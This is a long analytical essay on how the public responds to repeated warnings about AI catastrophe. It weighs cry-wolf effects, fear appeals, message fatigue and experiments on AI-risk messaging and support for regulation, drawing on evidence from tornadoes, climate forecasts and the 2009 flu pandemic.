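Whether the listener should still act depends on how much harm each kind of mistake does. Suppose ignoring a true warning does 100 times as much harm as heeding a false one. Heeding is then the better choice if trust × 100 is greater than (1 − trust) × 1, which means trust above 1 ÷ 101, or about 0.01. After forty extra false alarms, the listener's trust is still ten times that threshold.

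The next table adds a second listener, who also starts at 0.5 but on the strength of only one hit and one miss.

| Further false alarms | Trust after starting with 5 hits and 5 misses | Trust after starting with 1 hit and 1 miss |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 5 | 0.33 | 0.14 |
| 40 | 0.10 | 0.02 |
| 99 | 0.05 | 0.01 (break-even) |
| 495 | 0.01 (break-even) | 0.002 |

The second listener loses trust much faster because that trust was based on less experience. Most people have even less experience by which to judge AI companies' warnings, since they can't name a catastrophe that the companies correctly predicted.

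Katja Grace, an AI researcher, argues on her blog, worldspiritsockpuppet, that if a real attack is a hundred times as bad as a false alarm, it is worth putting up with as many as ninety-nine false alarms to prevent one attack. She thinks people now treat even one unfulfilled warning as a disgrace, and that this probably frightens people who see real dangers in AI into keeping quiet. She doesn't want to excuse alarmists indefinitely, though, and suggests collecting each person's predictions and scoring them.

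Her argument shows what listeners ought to do, but they may stop listening even when listening would benefit them. Other versions of the road-salting task show this. Salting cost $1,000 and a freeze on unsalted roads cost $6,000, so salting saved money on average whenever the chance of a freeze was above about 17%. Good advice to salt was therefore usually a false alarm. Even with that advice, students left the roads unsalted on 43% of the nights when the chance was just above the threshold. The experimenters then explained the arithmetic to some students and the long-run benefit to others, but neither explanation made them trust the advice more or decide better. So if a developer explains that one true warning justifies ninety-nine false alarms, people may understand the point and still stop listening.

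The argument also has trouble with very large harms. If extinction is a million times as bad as a needless law, the threshold falls to about one in a million, and almost any source would pass it. Anyone could then demand attention by describing a big enough disaster. People are right to resist this, even if they judge the probabilities correctly, because they have to divide their attention among many alarms and heeding one may mean neglecting another.

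*Socio-economic value of data-driven eruption forecasts* (Ardid, Dempsey and colleagues, 2026) applies the same reasoning to volcanoes. In 2014 Mount Ontake in Japan erupted with little warning and killed 63 people. The researchers ran a forecasting model on records from 2013 and 2014 and estimated that it would have cut losses by about 90%, despite 40 false alarms, because closing hiking trails is cheap. They estimated that the model's alerts would also have saved more than they cost at Mount Ruapehu in New Zealand, but only because the calculation included a disaster that could have happened and didn't. Towards the end of a long quiet period there, the alerts had cost more in total than doing nothing would have.

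These figures hold only if people respond to each alert as they did to the first, and nobody has shown that hikers who had already turned back forty times would do so again. Ardid and colleagues acknowledge this assumption, and support more frequent alerts only if the public keeps trusting and complying with them.

### Near misses and explanations

A disaster that almost happened can have the opposite effect from one that never came close. In *Close encounters*, the decision researcher Robin Dillon writes that a narrow escape makes some people more likely to prepare for the next disaster and others less likely. Her experiments with Catherine Tinsley and Matthew Cronin suggest that the response depends on how people interpret the escape. People whose house comes through a storm undamaged tend to conclude that it is safe, but if the storm also drops a tree on a neighbour's empty car, they are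 more inclined to think about what would have happened to somebody inside.

People who hear mainly that no one was hurt in the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face may feel safer than they did before it, while those who hear mainly about the attack may feel less safe.

Explaining a false alarm afterwards might also limit the damage. Breznitz gave the subject a chapter of his book. UCL Warning Research Centre (2023) advises agencies to be open with the public, because openness can reduce scepticism about the message and its source. It also notes that warnings about hazards with many false alarms become less effective over time. Agencies often don't explain their false alarms. Trainor and colleagues point out that the National Weather Service had no means of telling people that a tornado warning had been false, or why.

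A warning most needs explaining when the predicted harm doesn't happen because people acted on it. *Challenges and Strategies for the Development and Implementation*, a 2025 review of early-warning systems for diseases such as dengue, notes that when prevention succeeds, people see no outbreak and may doubt the warning and ignore the next one. Health officials can point to a neighbouring district that did nothing and had an outbreak, but AI companies that all slow down together will have no such comparison.

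OpenAI reported publicly on what came of its warning about GPT-2, but it is still too early for anyone to do the same for most later warnings.

### Expired forecasts of climate catastrophe

Sheltering from a tornado is a private act that takes a few minutes. Warnings about climate change are closer to warnings about AI, because heeding them means supporting costly policies for decades.

David Rode and Paul Fischbeck, in *Apocalypse Now? Communicating Extreme Forecasts* (2021), collected 79 predictions of climate catastrophe made since 1970. By the end of 2020, the predicted dates of 48 had passed. About 43% of the 79 mentioned no uncertainty. Predictions made before 2000 put the catastrophe 22 years away on average, and later ones put it 21 years away. Rode and Fischbeck point out that people can only ever see a forecast of apocalypse fail, and they worry that repeated failures undermine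 trust in climate science, much of which is solid.

They did not measure whether this has happened. If failed forecasts steadily reduced public concern, concern should have fallen as they accumulated. In Gallup's polls, the share of Americans who worried a great deal about global warming rose from 25% in 2011 to 45% in 2017, despite dozens of failed forecasts. Many things affect that number, including the weather, the economy and party politics, and it might have risen further without the failed forecasts.

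One reason may be that most people never heard of the forecasts or had forgotten them by the time the predicted dates passed. Opponents of climate policy remember them well and quote them often. Failed forecasts may therefore do harm mainly by giving arguments to people who already opposed it, an effect that would not necessarily appear in a national average.

### The 2009 flu pandemic

In June 2009 the World Health Organization declared a pandemic of H1N1 influenza, or swine flu. The following month British officials published a worst case of 65,000 deaths in the United Kingdom. Deirdre Hine's official review a year later counted 457 deaths. The disease killed perhaps 150,000 to 575,000 people worldwide in its first year, according to a later estimate, but to most people in rich countries it looked like a false alarm.

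The 2009 swine flu warnings are also the closest case to the developers' warnings because critics said that somebody was making money from them. Drug companies had sold governments huge stocks of vaccine. In 2010 the Parliamentary Assembly of the Council of Europe complained about unjustified fears and about secrecy over experts' links to those companies.

Adrian Bangerter and colleagues (2012) happened to be running a survey in Switzerland, and questioned the same 602 people in spring 2009 and a year later. Trust had declined in almost every institution they asked about, including medical organisations and the World Health Organization. The study had no comparison group from a year without a pandemic, so some of the decline may have had other causes.

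Behaviour changed too, at least in France. The government had ordered 94 million doses of the pandemic vaccine, but fewer than one person in ten took it. In the winter after the pandemic, the share of elderly and other vulnerable people who got the ordinary flu vaccine fell from about 60% to 52%. This could be a cry-wolf effect, but many French people had worried that the pandemic vaccine was unsafe, and that would also put them off the ordinary one.

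The damage did not stop people from responding to a later, worse pandemic. When the British government ordered people to stay at home in March 2020, 93% of those polled by YouGov supported the order. By then, people could see hospitals in Italy running out of room. A sceptical public can change its mind quickly once the danger is visible. That is reassuring about pandemics, but much less so about a danger that might become visible too late.

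### From storms to AI

Tornado warnings are frequent and local, and residents can find out within hours whether a tornado came. The average county in the study by Lim and colleagues had about 13 of them in five years. AI developers have issued many warnings since 2019, but the one about GPT-2 is almost the only one that can plausibly be considered settled. If people stop listening only after seeing warnings fail, a cry-wolf effect can hardly have begun.

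But people who can't see the outcome may count false alarms differently. If ten executives repeat the same warning and nothing happens, that is one false alarm, and a listener who began with 5 hits and 5 misses should go from 0.5 to 0.45. A listener who counts it as ten false alarms would drop to 0.25. This mistake is easy to make because developers often endorse one another's warnings and journalists repeat them in stronger words. Even people judging their own county's tornado warnings, who have far more to go on, have very little idea of the true record.

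When the South Carolina residents stopped relying on the governor, they could follow the storm on television and judge the danger to their own house. Independent scientists and outside evaluators could similarly inform the public about AI, but people can't watch a loss of control approaching as they can a storm. If they stop believing the companies, they may find it much harder to judge the danger for themselves.

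Evacuating is also a greater burden than voicing support for regulation. It means a motel bill, a traffic jam and perhaps lost wages, so people who have evacuated once for nothing have a reason to hesitate. Telling a pollster that AI companies need strict rules involves none of this, so false alarms should do less to discourage it. The rules themselves could be expensive if they delay useful medicines or close small companies, but that burden is spread widely and most people wouldn't notice their share.

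Storm warnings also come from public agencies, whereas AI warnings come from companies whose motives many people already suspect. Those people may take a year without a catastrophe as proof that the warnings were a sales pitch. The decline in trust after the 2009 pandemic is therefore probably a better guide than the tornado studies to how the companies' own reputations would suffer, because people could suspect both exaggeration and a profit motive then too.

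Amodei's forecast that AI agents could be capable of taking over the internet is more like a storm warning than most AI warnings are, because it covers a period that ends in September 2027. Researchers could ask the same people before and after that date how likely they think an AI catastrophe is, how much they trust Amodei and whether they favour particular rules. In South Carolina, officials lost credibility while people kept taking hurricanes seriously, but the researchers there began their work only after the second storm had passed.

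## Does frightening people make them turn away?

A frightening message usually moves people slightly towards what it recommends, and on average it does not make them turn away. But in most of the experiments behind this finding, people received a single health message that told them how to protect themselves. AI developers, by contrast, have repeated their warnings for years and seldom tell ordinary people anything they can do.

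Frightened people may avoid the subject because they believe the warning, so they can become indifferent even when the warning is true and they trust the speaker.

### How fear could lead to avoidance

In 1953 the psychologists Irving Janis and Seymour Feshbach reported an experiment in which American high school students heard one of three lectures about looking after their teeth. After the mildest lecture, a net 36% of students followed the advice better than before. After the most frightening one, which included pictures of diseased mouths, a net 8% did. According to *Appeal to fear in health care*, Janis and Feshbach thought that frightened people defend themselves by not paying attention, attacking the speaker, or avoiding the subject by forgetting the message or playing down the threat.

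Kim Witte, a communication researcher, built these reactions into a theory called the extended parallel process model, which she introduced in *Putting the fear back into fear appeals* (1992). Witte (1995), in *Generating Effective Risk Messages*, describes how a listener responds:

1. The listener judges the threat, meaning how bad the harm would be and how likely they are to suffer it. If the threat seems trivial or irrelevant, they ignore the message.
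2. If the threat seems serious, the listener judges efficacy. They consider whether the recommended action would work (response efficacy) and whether they could carry it out (self-efficacy). If the message doesn't cover this, they rely on what they already believe.
3. The listener weighs the threat against efficacy. If efficacy seems greater, they try to control the danger, for instance by following the advice. If the threat seems greater, they try to control their fear instead, by avoiding the subject, denying the danger or deciding that the speaker is manipulating them.

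People can ignore a warning because they don't think the danger threatens them, as happened with radon, a natural gas that causes lung cancer. In 1988 American officials urged 80 million households to test their homes for it. The test was simple and cheap, but few people responded.

"The critical point" is Witte's term for the moment when the threat begins to outweigh efficacy. Suppose a listener feels able to cope with a threat of up to 5 on a 10-point scale. A warning that raises the threat from 2 to 4 should make that listener more willing to act, but one that raises it to 6 should make them give up. If they think nothing can be done, any serious threat should make them give up at once.

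Witte puts nuclear accidents, radioactive waste and DNA technology among the hazards that people find terrifying and beyond their control. AI presumably belongs there too. After Chernobyl in 1986, European governments tried to reassure people that their own reactors were safe. In a poll near two French nuclear sites, only 11% wanted information about the risk of an accident, while 40% wanted to know what would protect the public if one happened. Witte concludes that officials should have told people what to do.

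Witte counts angry protests by people who live next to a reactor as a way of controlling fear, along with denial and avoidance. That makes sense for a private health risk, since getting angry at a doctor doesn't cure an illness. It fits politics less well, because protests are one of the main ways people get governments to regulate an industry. So even people who react as Witte expects may be far from indifferent to regulation.

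### What the experiments found

*Appealing to Fear* (Tannenbaum, Hepler and colleagues, 2015) combined experiments on 248 separate samples, with 27,372 people in total. Each experiment compared a frightening message with a milder one or with no message, and measured attitudes, intentions or behaviour. The average effect was 0.29 standard deviations in the direction the message recommended, which means the average person who saw the more frightening message ended up closer to its advice than about 61% of the comparison group.

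Tannenbaum and colleagues also tested the prediction that frightening messages backfire unless they include a statement about efficacy. The average effect was 0.43 with such a statement and 0.21 without one, so leaving it out halved the effect but did not reverse it. Some individual experiments did backfire, but they found no type of message, advice or audience for which frightening messages reliably backfired.

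Making a frightening message even more frightening doesn't seem to make it much more persuasive. In 21 samples that compared high fear with moderate fear, the difference was close to zero (−0.05). If this is also true of AI, a developer who warns of extinction will be about as persuasive as one who warns of a very serious cyberattack.

*Self- and Response Efficacy Information in Fear Appeals* (Bigsby and Albarracín, 2022), which mostly used experiments from the same collection, found that frightening messages worked better when they included a statement that the recommended action was effective. Assuring people that they could carry it out made no measurable difference. This surprised Bigsby and Albarracín, because the leading theories hold that people need both assurances.

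These results come mainly from health advice, which accounts for 202 of the 248 samples in the 2015 analysis. It is unclear how well frightening messages work on other subjects. Bigsby and Albarracín found an average effect of 0.06 for environmental topics and 0.55 for cancer, while Tannenbaum and colleagues had found 0.24 for the environment and society and 0.16 for cancer. The ranking of subjects therefore depends heavily on which experiments researchers include and how they analyse them.

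One of the few experiments about a threat to whole populations was a 1965 study of messages about nuclear fallout shelters. The frightening message worked well when it described the danger to the listener's family (0.84), made no difference when it described the danger to the nation (0.01), and seemed to backfire when it described the danger to the listener himself (−0.52). A warning of extinction describes a danger to all three. But each figure comes from fewer than 30 men, so the differences could easily be due to chance.

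### The critics' objection

Some health psychologists think frightening people is much less useful than these averages suggest. In *Threatening communication*, Peters, Ruiter and Kok (2013) included only experiments that varied both threat and efficacy and then measured behaviour. In the six that qualified, a greater threat changed behaviour only when efficacy was high, with an effect size of 0.31. They advised against threatening messages unless a pilot study had shown that the campaign would raise efficacy.

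Tannenbaum and colleagues published their larger analysis two years later, but it did not persuade the critics. Kok, Peters and colleagues still argued in *Ignoring theory and misinterpreting evidence* (2018) that fear appeals work only in rare circumstances and that people with low efficacy react defensively.

The critics are right that opinions and intentions are easier to change than behaviour. Carey, McDermott and Sarma (2013), in *The Impact of Threat Appeals on Fear Arousal and Driver Behavior*, combined 13 experiments and found that threatening messages frightened people a great deal but had no significant effect on laboratory measures of driving. *Message Effectiveness of Fear Appeals in Vaccination Communication Campaigns*, a 2024 review of 54 articles, reports that fear appeals generally had favourable effects on attitudes and intentions. Only one of the articles measured whether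 people got vaccinated, and in that one, fear made no difference.

This objection's relevance to AI depends on whether we want to explain attitudes or behavior. Support for regulation is an attitude, so the larger analysis is the better guide to it. The critics' evidence is more relevant to whether people vote or campaign for rules. Even in the six experiments that Peters and colleagues accepted, the threat had no detectable effect on people with low efficacy, so it failed to persuade them but did not backfire.

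### Doom and the climate

Climate change is a better comparison than tooth decay, since nobody can solve it alone and researchers have measured support for policies. The best-known evidence that frightening people can backfire comes from *Apocalypse Soon?* (2011), by Matthew Feinberg and Robb Willer. They had 97 students read an article about global warming that ended either in catastrophe or with possible solutions. After the catastrophic ending, students who believed strongly that the world is just became more sceptical about global warming. In a second experiment, with 45 people, they used a word puzzle to make some participants think of the world as just. After watching a frightening video, those participants were more sceptical than the others and less willing to cut their own emissions.

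Feinberg and Willer think that people who believe the world is just prefer to doubt a disaster that would kill innocent children, because it is hard to reconcile with that belief. Human extinction would be at least as unjust. But their 142 participants are too few to establish an effect that depends on differences between subgroups.

Willer was also one of many researchers on a far larger experiment. In *Addressing climate change with behavioral science*, Vlasceanu, Doell and colleagues (2024) randomly assigned 59,440 people in 63 countries to one of 11 short interventions or to a control group that read a literary passage. One intervention was a "doom and gloom" message about the consequences of climate change, so the experiment shows how a large and varied audience responds to such a message. It was not a replication of the 2011 study, because it used different material and didn't sort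 people by their belief in a just world.

| Outcome | Effect of the doom message |
|---|---|
| Belief in climate change | No fall on average |
| Support for climate policies | No fall on average, but a fall among people with low to moderate belief in climate change |
| Willingness to share climate information online | A rise of 12.1%, the largest of any intervention |
| Trees planted by doing a tedious task | A fall |

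The doom message therefore didn't make people in general disbelieve in the danger or oppose policies to deal with it. It even made sceptics more willing to share climate information.

The doom message may have reduced tree planting by using up people's patience rather than by making them feel helpless. Participants could plant up to eight real trees, one for each page of numbers they checked. The four interventions that reduced planting, including the doom message, also took the longest to complete. When Vlasceanu and colleagues adjusted for the time taken, five of the other interventions appeared to increase planting, but the doom message still didn't.

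The fall in policy support among doubters is more worrying for AI. It occurred among people whose belief in climate change was below about 65 on a 100-point scale. Most participants were well above that, with an average of about 86. Far fewer people are likely to be that sure AI could cause a catastrophe, so a similar reaction could affect a larger share of the audience. However, the evidence for this fall is weaker than the evidence for the average effects, because the researchers had to estimate what people believed before they saw the message.

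Other interventions did more for policy support. The most effective was asking people to write a letter, for a child to read in the future, about what they were doing for the climate. It raised support by 2.6 points out of 100 and worked on almost everyone except the firmest sceptics. Examples of successful collective action also raised support among people who already believed at least moderately in climate change. These examples are a kind of efficacy message, since they show that people acting together can get results.

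More cheerful messages can also discourage people from acting. In 2016 Matthew Hornsey and Kelly Fielding found that good news about progress on carbon emissions made people feel less at risk and so less motivated to do anything. A developer who wanted to give people hope would have to convince them that a catastrophe can be prevented without implying that somebody else is already preventing it.

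### The hundredth warning

Nearly all the evidence so far concerns people who saw one message once. People who follow the news have heard many warnings about AI, and could grow tired of them even if the first one impressed them.

In Tannenbaum and colleagues' published table of results, only three of the 127 articles separate people by how many times they saw a frightening message. Together they cover 291 people, about 1% of the total. In a 1969 study, the effect fell from 0.37 after one exposure to 0.10 after several. In a 1973 study, it was 0.22 after one exposure, 0.06 after two and −0.10 after three. In a 1977 study of dieting, frightening messages backfired after one exposure (−0.99) and slightly more after several (−1.23).

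All three suggest that the effects get weaker or worse with repetition. But the 1973 study had about 30 people in each comparison, so each of its figures has a margin of error of roughly ±0.7, and its apparent decline could be due to chance alone.

The dieting study also compared a very frightening message with a moderately frightening one. Women who saw the message once followed the advice better if it was very frightening (0.58), while women who saw it repeatedly did better with the moderate version (−0.43). If that held for AI, talk of extinction might be a reasonable way to get people's attention but a poor message to repeat, though a study of 78 dieters is weak evidence for this.

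Some better evidence for message fatigue comes from other fields. In 1979 John Cacioppo and Richard Petty played students a recorded argument for more university spending. Students who heard it three times agreed with it more than those who heard it once or five times. Cacioppo and Petty suggested that repetition first helps people understand an argument and then bores them. Health warnings on cigarette packets also lost some of their effect on smokers in Canada and the United States between 2002 and 2011. But a smoker who takes out a packet twenty times a day sees the same warning over 7,000 times a year, and very few people hear about AI that often.

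Jiyeon So and colleagues developed a questionnaire in 2017 to measure how much people feel overexposed to health messages, exhausted by them and bored with them. People who reported more of this fatigue were more inclined to avoid the messages. But this correlation doesn't show that repetition caused the avoidance, since someone who disliked a message from the start might also say they were sick of it.

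Other findings count against a general decline. People tend to find a statement more believable when they have heard it before, which psychologists call the illusory truth effect. And during the Covid-19 pandemic, governments repeated the same advice for months. Anna Petherick and colleagues (2021) analysed surveys of almost 240,000 people in 14 countries between March and December 2020, and found that people kept their distance from others somewhat less as time went on but wore masks more.

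The difference is probably due to how much effort each precaution took. Staying away from friends is hard to keep up, whereas wearing a mask soon becomes a habit. Favouring AI rules in a poll is easier than either, so fatigue probably reduces support in polls less than it reduces campaigning or reading about AI.

### Is there a limit to how much people can worry?

People might also turn away from AI because they have too many other things to worry about. In 2006 the psychologist Elke Weber described a "finite pool of worry", meaning that when people worry more about one danger, they worry less about others. Her examples included farmers in Argentina whose concern about politics fell as their concern about the climate rose, although the political risks had not changed.

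The pandemic gave researchers a good chance to test this, because it suddenly gave nearly everyone something new to worry about. Darrick Evensen and colleagues (2021) surveyed a British panel about climate change in April 2019 and again in June 2020. The panel's concern about the climate did not fall sharply, which is evidence against the idea that worry is finite.

But Oleg Smirnov and Pei-Hsun Hsieh (2022) found that people posted less about climate change on Twitter when Covid-19 was at its worst. Matthew Sisco and colleagues, including Weber herself, compared the two explanations in 2023 and found good evidence that attention is limited, but not that worry is. People who worried more about Covid-19 tended to worry more about climate change as well.

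So a war or a recession may push AI out of the news without making anyone less afraid of it. That would still hinder regulation, since politicians respond to what people are talking about. But the warnings would not be the cause, and more of them might even help by drawing attention back to AI. The next section describes experiments on Kayser-Bril's reverse worry, that talk of extinction draws attention away from present harm.

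### What are people supposed to do?

A nurse or a bus driver who believed everything in the extinction statement and *Pacing the Frontier* would still not know what they could do about the danger.

Some of what developers say could even make people feel helpless. Someone who hears Hubinger's estimate of the risk and his admission that Anthropic has no plan yet for superintelligence could reasonably conclude that the danger is grave and that nobody can prevent it. Witte expects that combination of beliefs to produce avoidance.

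Researchers have seldom tested frightening messages that cast doubt both on the recommended action and on people's ability to carry it out. Bigsby and Albarracín found only eight such comparisons, with 543 people. These messages seemed to do worse than others, but the difference was not statistically significant.

Distrust of the speaker may add to the problem. Tannenbaum and colleagues couldn't test whether frightening messages from self-interested sources work less well, because too few studies described the source. But one experiment in their collection combines a doubtful source with a lack of efficacy. In 1975, Fukada gave Japanese women frightening messages that recommended a test for syphilis. Each of the four comparisons below included 76 women.

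| Speaker | No efficacy statement | Efficacy statement |
|---|---|---|
| Less credible | −0.19 | 0.31 |
| More credible | 0.58 | 0.89 |

The only negative figure in the table is for the less credible speaker who said nothing about efficacy, the case closest to a distrusted AI executive who offers no advice. The study had so few women that this figure is statistically indistinguishable from zero, so the safest reading is that the message had no effect. The less credible speaker became somewhat persuasive when a statement about efficacy was added. But a medical test is a far easier remedy to believe in than an AI law.

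Regulation could supply the missing efficacy if people believed it would work. Judging by Bigsby and Albarracín's results, this belief matters more than people's belief that they personally can get a law passed. The survey by Bullock and colleagues is consistent with this, since much of the link between trust in government and support for AI rules depended on whether people thought governments had the power to regulate AI. A warning might therefore do more good if the speaker named a particular law and explained how it would reduce the danger. People who think that a foreign competitor would ignore the law, or that the companies wrote it, would still be hard to persuade.

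The advice also has to be worth following. BP promoted calculators that tell people their carbon footprint, and environmental agencies adopted the idea. *Behavioral interventions motivate action to address climate change* (2025) reports a large comparison of climate messages in which this kind of feedback failed to change behaviour. An AI company could similarly give worried people a task that keeps them busy without affecting the company.

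Political action, such as writing to a representative about a bill, has an advantage over dieting or giving up smoking because people don't have to do it every day. In the analysis by Tannenbaum and colleagues, frightening messages had twice as much effect when they recommended a one-time action (0.43) as when they recommended a lasting change of habits (0.21).

If people do feel helpless about AI, they will probably avoid thinking about it rather than start opposing regulation. They would skip articles about AI, change the subject and vote on other issues. Saying that the government should deal with AI may even be a comfortable way to stop worrying about it.

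## What happens when people are shown warnings about AI?

People who read that AI could cause a catastrophe usually become somewhat more worried about it. In the few experiments that also measured support for regulation, support rose. But nearly all the participants read a few headlines or articles in one sitting, so these experiments can't show what happens to people who hear the warnings for years from the companies that sell AI.

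### Does talk of extinction crowd out other worries?

Kayser-Bril and other critics worry that talk of extinction distracts people from the harm AI is already doing. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) tested this in three survey experiments with 10,800 people, 9,300 in the United States and 1,500 in Britain.

Hoes and Gilardi showed one group of participants five headlines, each with a short introduction, about AI as a threat to humanity's existence. A second group saw five about AI's present dangers, a third saw five about its benefits, and a control group saw none. ChatGPT had rewritten all the headlines from real ones in the style of the New York Times, so that the groups would read about different things in the same style. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various harms, how likely those harms were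 within ten years and how much they would matter.

The table shows how much the extinction headlines changed the average answer. The earlier figures are from February and May 2024, and the figures from the repeat are from June.

| What people rated | Earlier study | Repeat |
|---|---|---|
| AI's capability of causing existential harm (1–5) | +0.28 | +0.25 |
| AI's capability of causing immediate harm (1–5) | +0.18 | +0.12 |
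| Impact of immediate harm (1–10) | −0.42 | +0.11 |
| Likelihood of immediate harm (1–10) | +0.36 | +0.07 |

Hoes and Gilardi registered 69 hypotheses in advance. Even if all 69 effects were zero, the usual 5% standard would produce three or four false positives, so they corrected for this. After the correction, only the two figures in the first row and the +0.18 below them were statistically significant.

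If extinction headlines reduce concern about present harms, the effect is probably small. In May 2024, people who had seen these headlines thought present harms would matter less (−0.42), a result that only just missed significance after the correction. A larger repeat in June found a slight difference in the other direction. People in the June study also thought AI was more likely to cause immediate harm than an existential catastrophe, whatever they had read.

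But Kayser-Bril's complaint is mostly about officials, whom this experiment didn't test. A survey participant can rate two dangers at 8 out of 10, but a parliament with time for one AI bill has to choose between them. In a University of Zurich press release, Hoes said only that discussion of long-term risks is "not automatically" at the expense of alertness to present ones.

The experiment also doesn't settle whether warnings affect support for regulation. Hoes and Gilardi asked some participants whether they supported a petition for responsible AI development and would sign it, and in the second study they asked about support for AI policies. They don't report the results of these questions in the article, so people who cite it as proof that extinction warnings don't weaken support for rules are claiming more than it shows. The data are in a public archive, where somebody could check.

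### Support for rules

Johanna's Oxford master's dissertation, *Is fear productive when communicating AI x-risk?*, comes closer to the question. It describes an experiment in which 1,200 Americans read either nothing or one of three articles about how advanced AI could cause a catastrophe, through misuse or by escaping control. One article covered only the dangers, another stressed promising efforts to reduce them, and the third moved from fear to hope.

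All three articles increased support for a federal agency that would regulate AI much as the Food and Drug Administration regulates medicines. Support was highest after the hopeful article, but the differences between the three were small enough to be due to chance. Readers of the hopeful article found it more credible and had more faith that regulation would work. The frightening article most increased readers' estimate of the danger and their support for a six-month pause in AI development. Among its readers, 9% called the existential risk extremely high, compared with 2% of the control group.

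People found the frightening article less credible than the others, but it still made them more favourable to regulation. This is slight evidence against the critics' account of how warnings affect votes, in which lost credibility reduces support for rules.

Johanna tested only one article of each kind, so something other than tone may explain why one did better than another. Johanna also asks readers to treat the results with caution because the study tested too many things without firm hypotheses. These problems don't much affect the comparison with the control group, since all three articles moved support in the same direction.

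American researchers got a similar result in May 2024 with about 3,000 people. Those who read a mock news article about AI's risks to jobs, health care, privacy and education rated federal regulation 0.21 points more important on a seven-point scale than people who read only a definition of AI. An article about AI's benefits did not reduce support for regulation. The article about risks covered only everyday ones, so this is weaker evidence about warnings of extinction.

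Very short warnings seem to have little effect. In *Siri, Show Me Scary Images of AI* (2021), James Bingaman and colleagues showed some people a single sentence that ended with the possibility that AI "could spell the end of humanity". Of these, 55% supported developing AI, compared with 58% of those who saw no message.

Longer reading can shift opinion more, and the shift could help or hurt regulation. In *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026) mainly studied whether describing AI as though it were a person matters, and found that it made little difference. They also gave 97 Americans a "Doomsday" packet of excerpts from three published articles about catastrophic risks and major harm to society, and compared their answers before and after.

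Participants had a worse opinion of AI's effect on society after the reading. Hou and colleagues report a Bayes factor of about 147,000 for this change, meaning that participants' answers were about 147,000 times more likely if the reading changed opinions than if it didn't. Participants also became less confident that testing can make AI safe, with a Bayes factor of 37. The evidence was inconclusive on whether their fear of losing control of AI changed, which is surprising because the reading was about catastrophe. They blamed developers for AI's mistakes about as much as before.

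The fall in confidence about testing is less certain than a factor of 37 suggests. Hou and colleagues asked everyone one set of questions about testing before the reading and a different set after it, so part of the fall may come from the wording of the second set. If the fall is real, it matters because many proposed AI laws rely on tests. Someone who stops believing in tests might demand a ban on the most powerful systems or might decide that no law will help, and Hou and colleagues didn't ask which.

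### An evening at Harvard

On 11 March 2026, about 180 people attended a talk at Harvard University on the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) reports what 89 of them thought before and afterwards. Nate Soares, who co-wrote the book, spoke for about 13 minutes. Greg Kestin, who teaches physics at Harvard, then questioned him and raised counterarguments for 35 minutes, and the last 13 minutes went to the audience. Soares runs the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that doesn't sell AI, so the talk was not a warning from an AI developer.

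The average estimate of the chance that AI would cause extinction or a similarly permanent loss of human power rose from 50.5% before the talk to 56.9% after it, though 61% of people gave the same answer both times. The share who agreed with the 2023 extinction statement that reducing the risk should be a global priority rose from 93% to 96%, and the share who agreed strongly rose from 73% to 85%.

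These people had chosen to spend an evening on a book with that title, and they began with far higher estimates than AI researchers give. The survey had no control group. Some people may have raised their answers because they had just heard Soares's argument, even though the survey was anonymous. Another 40 people answered before the talk but not after it, and they may have been less impressed. Soares was also reporting on the effect of his own talk.

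The audience's earlier familiarity with the subject is more interesting than the average.

| How much they had heard before | People | Estimate rose | Estimate fell | Average change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 points |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 points |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 points |
| Expert level | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 points |

All these groups started with similar estimates, so greater initial worry doesn't explain why the more familiar groups moved less. This looks a little like message fatigue, but people who know an argument well also learn less from hearing it again and are likely to have settled views. Among those who had heard a great deal, only one person in 32 lowered their estimate, so even they showed no sign of a backfire. The fall among the experts comes from two people.

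The survey had no question about regulation. Kestin and Soares asked people to assume that AI companies would proceed "largely unimpeded", so people were estimating the danger without effective rules. A listener whose answer rose from 50% to 70% might have concluded that rules were urgent or that they were hopeless.

### The case for concrete messages

Some people who want strict AI rules have concluded that extinction is the wrong way to ask for them. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, accept that AI could kill everyone, but think most people can't engage with the idea. They give three reasons:

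1. People avoid thoughts of death. According to terror management theory, people who are reminded that they will die cling to their existing beliefs and dismiss or avoid the message.
2. People underestimate exponential growth. Something that doubles every year grows about a thousandfold in ten years, and few people guess anywhere near that. Warnings about AI that builds better AI depend on this kind of growth, so they feel unrealistic.
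3. People engage best with what they can relate to their own lives, which psychologists call the self-reference effect. Nobody has lived through an AI takeover.

All three come from research on other subjects, such as cancer care and advertising. Trippenbach and colleagues admit they have no direct experimental evidence that any of the three works this way for AI. They do have evidence that extinction messages motivate people less than other messages about AI.

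In October 2025, 1,063 Americans took a survey comparing 18 short messages about AI on six themes. Each person answered 15 questions. Each question showed four of the messages, and the person picked the one that would do most to make them act, for instance by signing a petition, and the one that would do least. Messages about jobs ranked first, followed by those about children. Extinction ranked last overall, but fourth among people aged 18 to 24.

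This method is good at ranking messages, but it can't show whether any of them works. Participants have to pick a worst message each time, so one theme would come last even if all 18 made people more willing to act. Trippenbach and colleagues suggest that a popular movement built around catastrophic risk might be "counterproductive", but no result in their message test supports that claim.

The ranking also fits badly with their first explanation, that reminders of death drive people away. Messages about weapons of mass destruction are about death on a huge scale, but they did moderately well. Trippenbach and colleagues partly attribute this to worries about world security at the time. They also report that Google searches for "AI regulation" stayed near zero after the extinction statement and rose only in August 2025, with news of a teenager's suicide after conversations with a chatbot.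 That story was a reminder of death too, so it should also have driven people away. The lack of personal reference points explains the difference much better, because any parent can imagine losing a child.

They see a possible counterexample in *The Day After*, a 1983 television film about nuclear war that affected public opinion and policy. They answer that viewers had seen pictures of Hiroshima, and many remembered the Second World War. That is a fair reply, but it again relies on experience rather than avoidance of death. The explanation about exponential growth remains untested, since they give no evidence comparing people who understand such growth with people who don't.

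There is some direct evidence that vivid stories about AI raise more concern than numbers do. *If trying to communicate about AI risks, make it vivid* describes a study of 1,794 people in the United States, Britain and Australia who each read one story about harm from AI. Every story increased concern, but those about an identifiable victim increased it more than those built on statistics, apparently because readers found them more vivid. FrameWorks Institute's *Framing the Social Implications of AI* (2026) likewise advises campaigners to use concrete examples from real life, and to explain that people design and run AI so that the public can see that AI can be influenced. An extinction warning could easily explain that people design and run AI, but it can't use a real-life example until something has gone wrong.

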